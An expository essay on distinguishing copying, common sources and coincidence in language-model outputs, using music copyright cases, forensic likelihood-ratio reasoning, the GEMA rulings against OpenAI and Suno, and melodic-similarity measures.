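# Distinguishing Copying from Independent Generation in Model Outputs

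## Copying, common sources and coincidence

A language model generates text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large collection of existing writing. Its output sometimes matches earlier human writing word for word. The model may have stored and reproduced the earlier text, both texts may derive from an older one, or the words may have been the most likely ones to come next. People need to tell these cases apart when they argue about copyright, measure what a model can do, or try to keep dangerous information out of it. Judges in music cases and scholars of disputed authorship worked on the same problem among human writers long before language models existed.

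Suppose two self-help books print "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a much-quoted line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, without credit, and the author of the earlier book accuses the author of the later one of copying. An investigator has four explanations to consider. The later author may have copied the line deliberately. The later author may also have read the earlier book years ago, forgotten it, and mistaken the line for a new thought, which music copyright law also treats as copying. Both authors may have got the line from Gretzky, in which case the resemblance is not a coincidence but the accusation is still wrong. Or the later author may have made the sentence up, which is conceivable because it is only nine everyday words.

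Because the match looks the same in all four cases, telling them apart depends on how long and unusual the shared wording is, whether the later author could have seen the earlier book, and how often people who never saw it write the same thing.

### The same explanations in a language model

Repeating text from the prompt, which a user or another program supplies, is the closest a model comes to copying from an open book. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, told OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries exactly. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. Half of the 6,000 entries were in the model's training data, and half appeared only after its training ended. The model reproduced 70.1% of the openings it had trained on and 70.6% of the others. A model with a search tool can also copy from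 its prompt, because the software places the retrieved page there. An exact quotation from that page is copying, but it is not evidence about what the model learned in training.

Prompts can also leak their targets in less obvious ways. One published test of memorization searches automatically for a prompt that makes the model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Using a slightly relaxed version of this test on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token Gretzky line. They then tried a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The search succeeded again, finding a 22-token prompt for the 23-token sentence, and the prompt contained several of Brunson's own words. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but passing this test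 is not evidence enough to show that it did.

Unconscious recall corresponds to memorization: during training the model stored information about a particular text, and it now gives that text an unusually high probability. Exact reproduction is a common way to look for it, though not everything a model reproduces exactly is memorized in this sense. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied Pythia, a family of small open models, using passages whose next 32 tokens a model reproduced exactly after reading the first 32. They sorted these passages into three groups:

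- *Recitation* covers passages with at least six copies in the training collection, such as Bible verses and software licences.
- *Reconstruction* covers simple patterns, such as a repeated phrase or a numbered sequence, which a model can continue correctly even if it never saw that particular passage.
- *Recollection* covers everything else, mostly passages that the model met only a few times.

Recitation made up most of the total at every model size. The share of recollection grew from 4.49% in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest, while reconstruction barely increased, presumably because even a very small model can continue a counting sequence. Pythia is old and small by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The reconstruction category is still useful because it contains exact matches that a model can produce without copying.

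The number of copies of a passage in the training data is also not enough to establish whether a model has memorized it. Hedderich (2026) again used Pythia in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* and found that the rest of training tends to make the model partly forget heavily duplicated passages. That explains why such passages need so much repetition to be memorized.

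Common sources complicate attribution for models as they do for authors. Suzanne Collins's novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after Llama 3.1's training ended, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven". If Llama completes one of those quotations, it has copied from Poe rather than Collins. An investigator who knew only that the novel was too recent for the training data might conclude that the model can produce Collins's prose independently. Cooper and colleagues had to find and remove the borrowed passages before using the novel as an example of unseen text.

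### Token probabilities and predictable text

The counterpart of chance in a model is predictability, which is much less random than the word "chance" suggests. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software around it then either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the process repeats.

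The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token continuation has a probability of about 35% and a 50-token one about 0.5%. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the probability of a 50-token continuation is roughly one in a quadrillion. Greedy decoding would produce the text every time in all of these examples, provided the right token was the most likely at each step, but random sampling would almost never produce the 50-token continuation with a probability of 0.5 per token.

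A token can have a high probability because the model memorized the passage or because any competent reader of English would guess it. For example, a reader can guess "America" after "the United States of" without having seen the document. To measure how far such guessing goes, Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the 50-token openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. They then compared its greedy continuations with the real ones. The model matched the next token in 65% of the training passages and 58% of the later ones. It matched the next 50 tokens in 0.74% of the training passages and 0.02% of the later ones. That 0.02% was one passage, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so the model matched none of the passages that were really new to it at that length.

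A long match is much better evidence of copying than a short one, but length alone is not enough. A list of the integers from 1 to 40 is long, and any model will complete it. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a model would be to produce the text without having seen it, so researchers calibrate their thresholds on comparable unseen text.

### Error rates and odds

Any test that labels outputs as copied or independent will make two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate is the share of independently produced items that it wrongly labels as copied. Its false negative rate is the share of copied items that it misses. The share of "copied" labels that are correct depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of copied items among everything tested.

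The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019) illustrates this with a medical test. Of 1,000 people, 10 have a disease. The test misses 20% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, so it flags 8 sick people and 99 healthy ones. A person who tests positive has about a 7% chance of being ill. Doctors given these figures often put that chance at 80%, which is the chance that a sick person tests positive.

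The likelihood ratio puts the two error rates into one number: how many times more probable the evidence is if copying occurred than if it did not. For a positive result, it is the share of copied items that the test catches divided by the false positive rate. It combines with the base rate, written as odds, by simple multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that among the outputs under test there is one copied item for every 100 independent ones, and that a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 50. The posterior odds are 1/100 × 50, or 1 to 2. Copying is now far more likely than it was before the test, and still only half as likely as the alternative. In whole numbers, take 10,100 outputs and a test that catches half of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

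| | Copied | Independent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,900 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

Two out of three accusations of copying are false, even though the test correctly classifies 99% of independent outputs. If copied and independent outputs had been equally common, the same likelihood ratio would have given odds of 50 to 1 in favor of copying.

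In the Wikipedia results, a one-token match is almost no evidence that a passage was in the training data, since its likelihood ratio is 65/58, or about 1.1. A 50-token match has a ratio of 0.74/0.02, or 37, and the true figure is probably higher, because the only match among the supposedly unseen passages was not really unseen. The absence of a 50-token match has a ratio of about 0.99. The model failed to reproduce more than 99% of its training passages at that length, so a failure is almost no evidence of whether it trained on the text.

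In forensic work, different people usually handle the two halves of the calculation. In *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, which deals with disputed authorship, the expert's job is to calculate a likelihood ratio from the texts to help the court decide the case. The prior odds depend on everything else the court has heard.

People sometimes mistake the chance of a match given no copying for the chance of no copying given a match. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy, a term that Thompson and Schumann introduced in 1987, according to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025). The Royal Statistical Society repeats an example credited to John Maynard Keynes, in which the Archbishop of Canterbury deals himself a straight flush at poker. An honest dealer does so about once in 72,000 hands. The chance that the Archbishop is honest is much higher than 1 in 72,000, because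 archbishops who cheat are even rarer than such hands.

An expert witness made this mistake in the English rape case *R v Doheny*. The expert put the chance of finding the observed combination of DNA and blood groups at about 1 in 40 million. When the prosecutor asked how likely it was that the stain came from anyone other than Doheny, the expert gave the same number. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal. The equivalent mistake with a language model is to conclude from "unseen text matches this well once in 10,000 times" that "there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model did not copy".

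A related error is to multiply the probabilities of events as if they were independent when they are not. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering two of her sons. At the trial, a paediatrician squared a figure of roughly 1 in 8,500 for one cot death to get 1 in 73 million for two. That calculation assumes that a first death in a family does not make a second more likely, although genetic or environmental causes could have affected both children. The token calculation above avoids this problem because each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. But someone who multiplies the separate probabilities of five matching passages in one document makes the same error, because all five may come from the same standard contract.

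### What searching does to coincidence

Many matches are found by searching an enormous archive, not by comparing an output with one suspected source. If each independent work has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the output, a search through ten million of them should turn up about ten matches by coincidence. The chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. So even if the one-in-a-million figure is accurate for each comparison, it may give no reason to suspect copying when the match came from a search this large.

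Birthdays show the same effect on a smaller scale. The Royal Statistical Society notes that in a room of 30 people, the chance that someone shares your birthday is about 8%, while the chance that any two people share one is about 71%. Similarly, an accuser who searches until something matches is more likely to find a coincidental match than one who names the earlier work before looking.

Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, give the general formula. If one comparison produces a false match with probability e, then n independent comparisons produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one false match over 1,000 comparisons is 63.2%. They also point out that examiners often make many comparisons without counting them. To decide whether a tool cut a wire, an examiner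 slides the wire along a test cut until the scratches line up. For a 2 mm wire and a 15 mm blade with two edges, that takes at least 15 separate comparisons, and up to about 40,000 overlapping ones at the resolution of a digital scan. Plagiarism software makes a similar search when it compares a passage with each part of every document in a collection. Overlapping comparisons are not independent, so the formula does not apply directly to the 40,000, but the risk of a false match still grows with the length of the search.

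After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, investigators wrongly accused Brandon Mayfield based on a fingerprint. Vanderplas and colleagues list the size of the database among the root causes, because it was large enough to contain an unusually close print from the wrong person. They want examiners to report how many items they searched and how many results came back. The same information would be useful from anyone who prompts a model thousands of times and publishes the one output that matches a book.

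Searching is still worthwhile because a longer search is more likely to find the right match as well as a wrong one, as Vanderplas told the University of Nebraska-Lincoln (2024). Some matches are also better candidates than others. A book, many copies of which were in the model's training data, is a much better candidate than one that came out after training ended. Treating ten matching works as equally likely sources would be a mistake similar to what the Royal Statistical Society calls the defence fallacy. If a DNA profile fits 10 people out of 100,000, the defendant's chance of being the source is 10% only if all 100,000 were equally plausible beforehand.

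### Benchmark scores and dangerous content

Many benchmarks, the standard question sets used to measure what models can do, are public, so their questions and answers can easily end up in training data. A model that has memorized an answer may be unable to solve the next problem of the same kind, so testers who miss the copying credit it with a skill it may lack. Testers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real ability as copying. Suppose instead that a model correctly describes a difficult step in making a toxin. If it memorized the step from one document, removing that document and its near-duplicates from the training data might fix the problem. But the same filtering would leave the ability in place if the model worked the step out from ordinary chemistry, and a developer who mistook the answer for recall would believe the model safer than it is.

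## How courts infer copying from similarity

A songwriter who suspects plagiarism rarely has a witness to it, so courts infer copying from circumstantial evidence. In the United States, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant had access to the earlier work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to hear or read it, and that the two works are similar enough to make copying a plausible explanation. A plaintiff without evidence of access has one other option, which Reynolds describes in *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism*. A qualified expert can testify to "striking similarity", a resemblance that only copying can explain, not coincidence, independent creation or a common source. The jury may then infer access from the resemblance.

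In terms of odds, access mostly affects the prior and similarity supplies the likelihood ratio. A plaintiff with weak evidence of access starts with lower odds of copying and needs a more unusual resemblance. In an ordinary American or English civil case, the final odds only have to be better than even, though judges and juries weigh the evidence without calculating odds.

### Copying and infringement

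Copying alone does not prove infringement, which also depends on what the defendant took. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues explain in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) that courts set aside whatever copyright does not protect, such as facts, ideas and stock devices, and compare what remains. A news report that mostly conveys facts has "thin" protection, which covers only near-verbatim copying. A novel has "thick" protection, so the novelist may be able to sue over reworded scenes that reuse distinctive characters. However, a composer who independently writes a song identical to an existing one does not infringe and, at least in theory, also owns a copyright in it.

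American courts confusingly use "substantial similarity" in two senses. It can mean enough resemblance to suggest copying, or that the defendant took enough protected material to matter legally. Tests for the second sense vary by region, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires an objective comparison and then asks how an ordinary observer would respond. The federal appeals court that covers New York asks whether the defendant took too much of what pleases lay listeners.

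Only the factual half of this inquiry, whether copying occurred, matters for deciding whether a model remembered a benchmark answer. A model that memorized the answer has copied it, even if the answer is a bare number that copyright doesn't protect.

### Harrison and the Bee Gees

In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), the owner of the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine" sued George Harrison over "My Sweet Lord". Both songs repeat a three-note phrase several times, then a five-note phrase several times, with the same grace note in the same place. Judge Richard Owen accepted that each phrase was common on its own, but even Harrison's expert had never come across the sequence elsewhere. Access was easy to show because "He's So Fine" had topped the American charts for five weeks in 1963. Owen decided that Harrison had subconsciously remembered a tune that worked rather than copying it deliberately,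 and held that this was still infringement.

Nobody could check that finding, because Harrison said he arrived at the song by improvising with other musicians, and a composer who had never heard the Chiffons could have given the same account. Owen relied on an unusual sequence of notes and on how hard it would have been for Harrison to avoid hearing the Chiffons' song.

In *Selle v. Gibb*, the plaintiff showed that two songs were similar but not that the Bee Gees had access to his. Ronald Selle wrote "Let It End" in 1975 and sent it to 14 publishers. Eleven returned it and three never replied. In 1978 he heard the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" and took it for his own song. At the trial in 1983 his expert, the music theorist Arrand Parsons, showed the jury that 24 of the 34 notes in the first eight bars of "Let It End" matched the pitch of notes at or near the same point in the Bee Gees'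 song. Maurice Gibb of the Bee Gees listened to an excerpt of "Let It End" and identified it as "How Deep Is Your Love". The jury found for Selle.

The judge overturned the verdict, and the appeals court agreed. Selle could not connect any of the publishers with the Bee Gees, so the case depended on striking similarity, and Parsons had not addressed the possibility of a common source. Parsons also admitted that he had never compared two popular songs before and did not know whether popular songs in general resemble one another a great deal. The jury therefore had only half of a likelihood ratio, because Parsons could count the matching notes but could not say how often two unrelated pop songs match as closely.

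The appeals court added that even a striking similarity would not let a jury infer access if the plaintiff had kept the song under lock and key. The prior odds would then be close to zero, and almost no resemblance could overcome them. The Bee Gees testified that they had written the song together at a French chateau, and produced a tape of the session. Reynolds considers the tape weak evidence, because a recording of people composing does not show what they had heard before.

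Selle's discovery also came from a search, though an unplanned one. A worldwide hit reaches a large share of the people who have ever written a song, and each can compare it with their own work. Some amateur may well find a match as close as Selle's by coincidence, and only those who find a match go to court.

### Does more access mean less similarity?

For years the Ninth Circuit followed the inverse ratio rule, which let strong evidence of access make up for weaker similarity. It abandoned the rule in 2020, in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*. The trustee for the songwriter Randy Wolfe claimed that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" copied "Taurus", an instrumental Wolfe wrote for the band Spirit. A jury had found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the two works were not substantially similar, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The judges called the rule illogical. They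 thought that access meant less and less now that people can stream almost anything on demand, and that the rule unfairly favored the owners of the most popular works.

Part of the old rule makes sense. If a guitarist heard "Taurus" every night for a month, a modest resemblance in the guitarist's next song is better evidence of copying than the same resemblance in a stranger's. But the guitarist's listening doesn't give Wolfe ownership of a common descending line. The judges still allowed access to serve as circumstantial evidence of copying, but not to show that the two works are substantially similar.

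In *Sheeran v. Chokri* (2022), an English court found that Ed Sheeran had not copied the hook in "Shape of You", either deliberately or subconsciously, so it did not reach the question of how much he had taken. Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue said the hook came from their 2015 song "Oh Why". Both hooks climb the first notes of the minor pentatonic scale, a five-note scale common in pop and blues. Chokri's side had tried to get "Oh Why" to people around Sheeran, but Mr Justice Zacaroli found the evidence that Sheeran had heard it no more than speculative. The judge also examined how the phrase had developed during the writing session and its similarity to other parts of "Shape of You", and concluded that it came from other sources. Sheeran said afterwards that coincidence is bound to happen when 60,000 songs are added to Spotify every day and there are only 12 notes.

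### Earlier works and missing error rates

Defendants' experts commonly look for prior art, meaning earlier works that contain the disputed phrase. In *Skidmore* the defense expert testified that the descending line in "Taurus" was a convention more than 300 years old, and the defense's examples included "Chim Chim Cher-ee" from *Mary Poppins*. The Bee Gees' lawyer confronted Selle with the Beatles' "From Me to You". An earlier example may be a common source for both works, and it is some evidence that composers arrive at the phrase without copying the plaintiff.

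However, a handful of examples does not show how common the phrase is. An expert who is free to search several centuries of music will find precedents for many short phrases, even rare ones. A more useful measure would be the share of comparable songs that contain the phrase, in a sample the expert chose without the dispute in mind. Even that share could overstate how often the phrase arises by coincidence, because some of the songs may have copied it from one another.

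Experts rarely offer such a figure, or say how often their method would mistake independently written songs for copies. American federal judges can ask for that error rate, since the Supreme Court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) listed a technique's known or potential error rate among the things to consider before admitting scientific evidence. But music experts mostly testify from experience, and Reynolds complains that many of them count matching notes and ignore the notes' role in the song. A count of 24 out of 34 means little until someone has made the same count for pairs of unrelated songs.

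An expert's accuracy is also hard to measure when nobody knows which songs are copies. Researchers have tested similarity algorithms against court verdicts, but a verdict is an inference from incomplete evidence.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I applied this kind of reasoning to a language model. GEMA, the German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court ruled largely in GEMA's favor in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), which translates roughly as "unlawful reproduction through memorization of works in and by an AI language model."

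Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, so GEMA did not have to prove access. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT and custom assistants based on GPT-4o for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus or particular verses. ChatGPT did not search the web for its answers, which rules out copying from a retrieved page. The lawyers had told the custom assistants that they were experts who knew all lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full.

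The answers contained recognizable parts of all nine lyrics, often mixed with invented lines. OpenAI objected that GEMA had tried its prompts repeatedly, had steered the assistants by calling them experts, and had obtained mostly hallucinations. To show that a user can provoke a match, OpenAI presented a prompt with 13 riddles whose one-word answers, strung together, made up lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example helped GEMA, because the riddles gave the model the lyrics word by word, whereas GEMA had named a song and left the model to supply the words. The judges discussed coincidence only very briefly and ruled it out because the lyrics were long and complex.

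That is surely right for the longer matches. ChatGPT reproduced the first verse and chorus of Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", about 75 words, without an error. The model in Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment never matched even 50 tokens of a passage that was really new to it.

Coincidence is harder to rule out for the shortest match, which came from Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" ("Men"). ChatGPT got the first 15 words of the first verse right and made up other lines. Four of the 15 are the title word, which begins every line, leaving 11 for the model to guess. If a model that had never seen the song had a 50% chance of guessing each one, it would get all 11 about once in 2,000 attempts. At 20% each, it would succeed about once in 49 million. Even 20% seems high for a lyric when the prompt contains little more than the title, but both rates are invented for illustration, and the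 court cited no measured ones.

To measure how often the models match lyrics without copying them, GEMA could have asked the same questions about songs released after the models' training ended. If 300 such songs had produced no 15-word match, the true rate would very probably be below 1%. To be fair to OpenAI, GEMA would have had to make as many attempts per song as it made for the nine songs in the case.

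ChatGPT reproduced the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" exactly but invented a first verse when the lawyers asked for it. The invented verse shows what the model writes for that song when it does not have the words, and it does not match the original. This makes it harder to explain the exact chorus as a good guess, although OpenAI treated such mixtures of exact and invented lines as evidence against memorization.

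Because OpenAI had trained on these lyrics, the prior odds of copying were also high, and the judges were probably right about all nine. The same 15 words would be weaker evidence against a model whose training data nobody outside its developer knows. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, writes that comparing the lyrics with the outputs convinced the court even without knowledge of the specific training data. The court was more cautious in the judgment itself, endorsing a simple comparison where the training data are known and otherwise pointing to measures of how certain the model was of its output.

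The ruling is under appeal at the Higher Regional Court of Munich, according to *GEMA v Suno AI*, an August 2026 note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

### GEMA v. Suno

The same chamber ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. This case is more instructive for anyone who works on melodies, because the dispute was about melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement rather than words. Access was again not in doubt. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* reports that nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the six works. The judges found that Suno's model contained the songs in reproducible form.

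According to *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a summary of the judgment by the law firm SKW Schwarz, GEMA used between four and 176 prompts per song to obtain its evidence. Each prompt contained only the original lyrics, the title and a musical style. When the judges considered whether the songs were original enough for copyright, they listened to the tracks in court and read expert opinions from both sides. They refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert because they considered themselves part of the musically informed public.

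GEMA's prompts did not contain the melodies, but they contained more information about them than a title would. Lyrics restrict the rhythm, because the syllables have to fit, and a style restricts the harmony. Making 176 attempts also made a chance resemblance more likely. If one output in 100 resembled a song by chance, the probability of at least one resemblance in 176 independent attempts would be 83%. One in 100 is probably far too high for a whole melody, but it may not be for a short hook. A fair comparison would use songs written after Suno's training, supply their lyrics, titles and styles, generate the same number of versions and count the resemblances.

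The number of attempts did count against GEMA on one of its alternative claims. The judges dismissed that claim because some outputs had taken up to 176 identical prompts, so they were not satisfied that users could access the songs whenever they chose. This ruling is not final either.

### Access when a model has read much of the web

Proving access helps against a human defendant because most people have not heard most songs. A model trained on much of the public web has probably processed any widely published text. The Ninth Circuit's concern about streaming applies even more strongly here, since access to almost every candidate source does little to show which one was copied. If an output matches a sentence on 40 web pages, the model may well have been trained on all 40.

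Access also does not show that training left much of a trace, since OLMo 2 could not reproduce most of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on. A plaintiff who proves that a text was in the training data has shown that copying was possible, but still needs evidence from similarity to show that it happened.

Proof that the model had no access to the text, for example because it was published after training ended, counts for more, provided that the text does not quote something older. Training data can also be a better record of access than a songwriter's memory. A developer that has kept the data can search them for the disputed passage and count the copies. Outsiders usually cannot, so they infer from a match that the text was in the data. This is the striking-similarity argument, and whoever makes it has to rule out coincidence and a common source, which Selle failed to do.

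### The 2026 dispute over memorization research

Computer scientists have recovered long passages of some books from language models. Legal scholars and computer scientists disagree about what such results prove in a copyright case.

Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization is not equivalent to copying, and is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. By "copying" they mean a reproduction that counts in law, so they do not deny that models can output remembered text. They object in particular to how much the person doing the extraction contributes. Researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book, and Getty Images got an image generator to produce its trademark by imitating the wording of its own captions. They point out that an encrypted PDF contains all the information in a document but is arguably not a copy if nobody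 has the key. They add that theoretical results on how much information a model retains cannot separate protected expression from everything else. They want evaluators to judge the risk based on a model's outputs.

Lemley and Cooper take extraction more seriously as evidence about the model itself. They think it shows that the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, encode the text in some form. If the weights contain a copy, anyone who downloads the model makes another one, even if the model never outputs a word of the book. Yet they expect American courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, which they call unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss. Courts have split on the issue. The Munich judges held that a model with memorized lyrics contains copies of them, while the English High Court decided in 2025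 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. No American court had addressed the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

The two papers are more similar than their titles suggest, since the effort and prior knowledge needed to extract the work matter in both. There is no agreed limit on either. GEMA's requests for lyrics by title should satisfy almost any version of the test. A melody that takes 176 attempts to extract might not, even though the Munich judges held that Suno's model contained it.

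The objections of Haviv and colleagues are easier to answer when the question is only whether an output came from a particular training text. A long excerpt in the prompt does make the next passage easier to guess, but researchers can prompt the model with equally long excerpts from books it wasn't trained on and see how often it guesses what follows. Whether the text is protected by copyright doesn't matter here, because a model can also memorize a date or a formula that nobody owns. Extraction research has more difficulty with infringement that doesn't repeat text. A model may infringe by writing a new scene about a protected character, and a test for matching text would miss it.

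## Measuring musical similarity and accidental resemblance

Ronald Selle's expert counted matching notes in only one pair of songs. Software can apply one counting rule to any number of pairs, so researchers can compare scores from cases that plaintiffs won with scores from cases they lost. It is harder to find out how often people write matching melodies by accident.

### Percent melodic identity

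Percent melodic identity began as a way to study how folk tunes change over time. Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, applied it to lawsuits. The method has four steps:

1. Write out each melody as a sequence of notes and transpose both into the same key.
2. Ignore rhythm by giving every note the same length.
3. Line up the two sequences with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare proteins. It can leave gaps in either sequence, and it finds the alignment with the best total score after rewarding matches and penalizing mismatches and gaps.
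4. Count the identical notes (ID) and divide by the average length of the two melodies (L₁ and L₂).

PMI = 100 × ID / ((L₁ + L₂) / 2)

"Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" opens with the notes C C G G A A G. Suppose another melody runs C G G A G. With two gaps in the shorter melody, all five of its notes line up with matching notes in the longer one. Dividing these five matches by the melodies' average length of six notes gives a melodic identity of 5/6, or 83%.

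*Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) gives similarity scores for some real disputes. Two Japanese pop choruses scored 100%, and the publisher of the later song admitted infringement. "He's So Fine" and "My Sweet Lord" scored above 50%. The main disputed phrase in Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" scored 45% against Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". Two random melodies built from the same scales match at least that well about one time in five.

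The method also counts every matching note equally, whether it belongs to an ordinary run down the scale or to a leap that few other songs contain.

### Giving rare patterns more weight

Courts consider how common the shared material is. In *Vargas v. Pfizer* (2005), an advertisement for the drug Celebrex had nearly the same drum pattern as an earlier recording. The judge dismissed the case because the pattern was common and the plaintiffs had not ruled out independent creation.

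In 2009, Pendzich and Müllensiefen published a similarity score for melodies based on this idea. They first convert a melody into intervals, the distances between neighboring notes, so that its key doesn't matter. The first two lines of "Twinkle, Twinkle" have 14 notes, which give 13 intervals. In semitones, the smallest steps on a piano, these are 0, +7, 0, +2, 0, −2, −2, 0, −1, 0, −2, 0, −2. Pairing each interval with the next gives 12 short patterns, nine of them different.

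Each pattern then gets a rarity weight, which the researchers borrowed from text search:

rarity weight = log (songs in the collection / songs that contain the pattern)

A pattern that occurs in every song has a weight of zero. The collection holds 14,063 pop songs. One version of the score multiplies the rarity weight by the pattern's share of the melody:

| Pattern (semitones) | Count | Share of 12 | Rarity weight | Share × rarity |
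|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, +7 | 1 | 0.083 | 1.57 | 0.131 |
| +7, 0 | 1 | 0.083 | 1.36 | 0.113 |
| −1, 0 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.74 | 0.062 |
| 0, −1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.51 | 0.043 |
| 0, −2 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.16 | 0.040 |
| −2, 0 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.22 | 0.037 |
| +2, 0 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.28 | 0.023 |
| 0, +2 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.23 | 0.019 |
| −2, −2 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.19 | 0.016 |

(Pendzich and Müllensiefen's own worked example divides by nine, the number of different patterns, although their formula calls for 12. That makes every product a third larger but leaves the order unchanged.)

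The highest-scoring pattern is the one that opens "Twinkle, Twinkle", a repeated note followed by a leap of seven semitones. If the logarithm is natural, about one pop song in five contains this pattern. About 85% contain a repeated note followed by a step down of two semitones, so that pattern scores much lower even though "Twinkle, Twinkle" uses it three times.

To compare two melodies, the researchers used several formulas. The most successful family comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 model of how people judge similarity:

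σ(s, t) = f(s ∩ t) / [ f(s ∩ t) + α f(s \ t) + β f(t \ s) ]

Here s is the set of patterns in the plaintiff's melody and t is the set in the defendant's. The patterns they share are s ∩ t, those only in the plaintiff's melody are s \ t, and those only in the defendant's are t \ s. The function f adds up the patterns' rarity weights, while α and β set how much the unshared patterns on each side lower the score. With α = 1 and β = 0, the score is the share of the plaintiff's melody, weighted by rarity, that also occurs in the defendant's. The researchers calculate the score for patterns of one to four intervals and average the results.

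Suppose the plaintiff owns "Twinkle, Twinkle", whose nine patterns have rarity weights that add up to 5.26. A song that contains only the two patterns with the big leap scores 2.93/5.26, or 0.56. A song that contains only the other seven scores 0.44. An unweighted count would rank the second song higher, because it shares seven of the nine patterns and the first shares two.

Müllensiefen and Cason (2012) argue in *Singing from the same sheet* that the formula fits the law as well as the data. It gives common motives low weights, in line with the rule that copyright does not protect commonplace ideas. Setting β to zero matches the English rule that what matters is how important the copied part is to the earlier work, not to the defendant's. The version with β set to zero also agreed best with the courts' decisions.

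### How often the scores match verdicts

Researchers have mostly tested these methods by checking whether a high score coincides with a finding of infringement. The last column below shows how many cases a person would get right by always guessing the sample's more common verdict.

| Method | Cases | Verdicts matched | Always guessing the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity-weighted patterns (2009) | 20 | 18 | 13 |
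| Melodic identity (2018) | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| Melodic identity (2020) | 17 | 12 | 9 |
| Melodic identity (2023) | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| Listeners' average ratings (2023) | 40 | 33 | 22 |

The first two rows use the same cases. Savage and colleagues report that courts found infringement in five of the seven cases that scored above 50%, and no infringement in 11 of the 13 that scored below. They attribute the four exceptions to factors other than melody. For example, Selle's case scored high but failed for lack of access, and in *Fantasy v. Fogerty*, John Fogerty had written both songs, so his own style could explain the resemblance.

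In *Perceptual Vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement*, Yuan, Oishi and colleagues (2020) found that judgements based on melodic identity matched 12 of 17 verdicts. For a 2023 study, the team gathered 40 cases from seven jurisdictions, dating from 1915 to 2018, including disputes about lyrics and rhythm. Of the 51 listeners they recruited, 28 heard the recordings and 23 heard piano versions of the melodies and read the lyrics separately. The listeners rated each pair's similarity from 1 to 5 and said whether they thought the later song infringed.

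Those yes-or-no answers agreed with the courts 57.9% of the time for the recordings, 57.5% for the melodies and 51.5% for the lyrics. The paper also reports a maximum accuracy of 83% for people who heard the recordings. That figure appears to come from averaging all 28 listeners' similarity ratings for each case and then choosing the cut-off that best separates the two verdicts, rather than from the best individual listener. Averaging cancels out some individual mistakes, and the fitted cut-off corrects for the listeners' reluctance to call anything infringement. The two figures are therefore compatible, but the 57.9% better represents a juror judging alone.

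The best cut-off for melodic identity was 44.6%. It correctly flagged 14 of the 18 infringing pairs, a sensitivity of 0.78. It also wrongly flagged 6 of the 22 non-infringing pairs, a false positive rate of 27%, corresponding to a specificity of 0.73.

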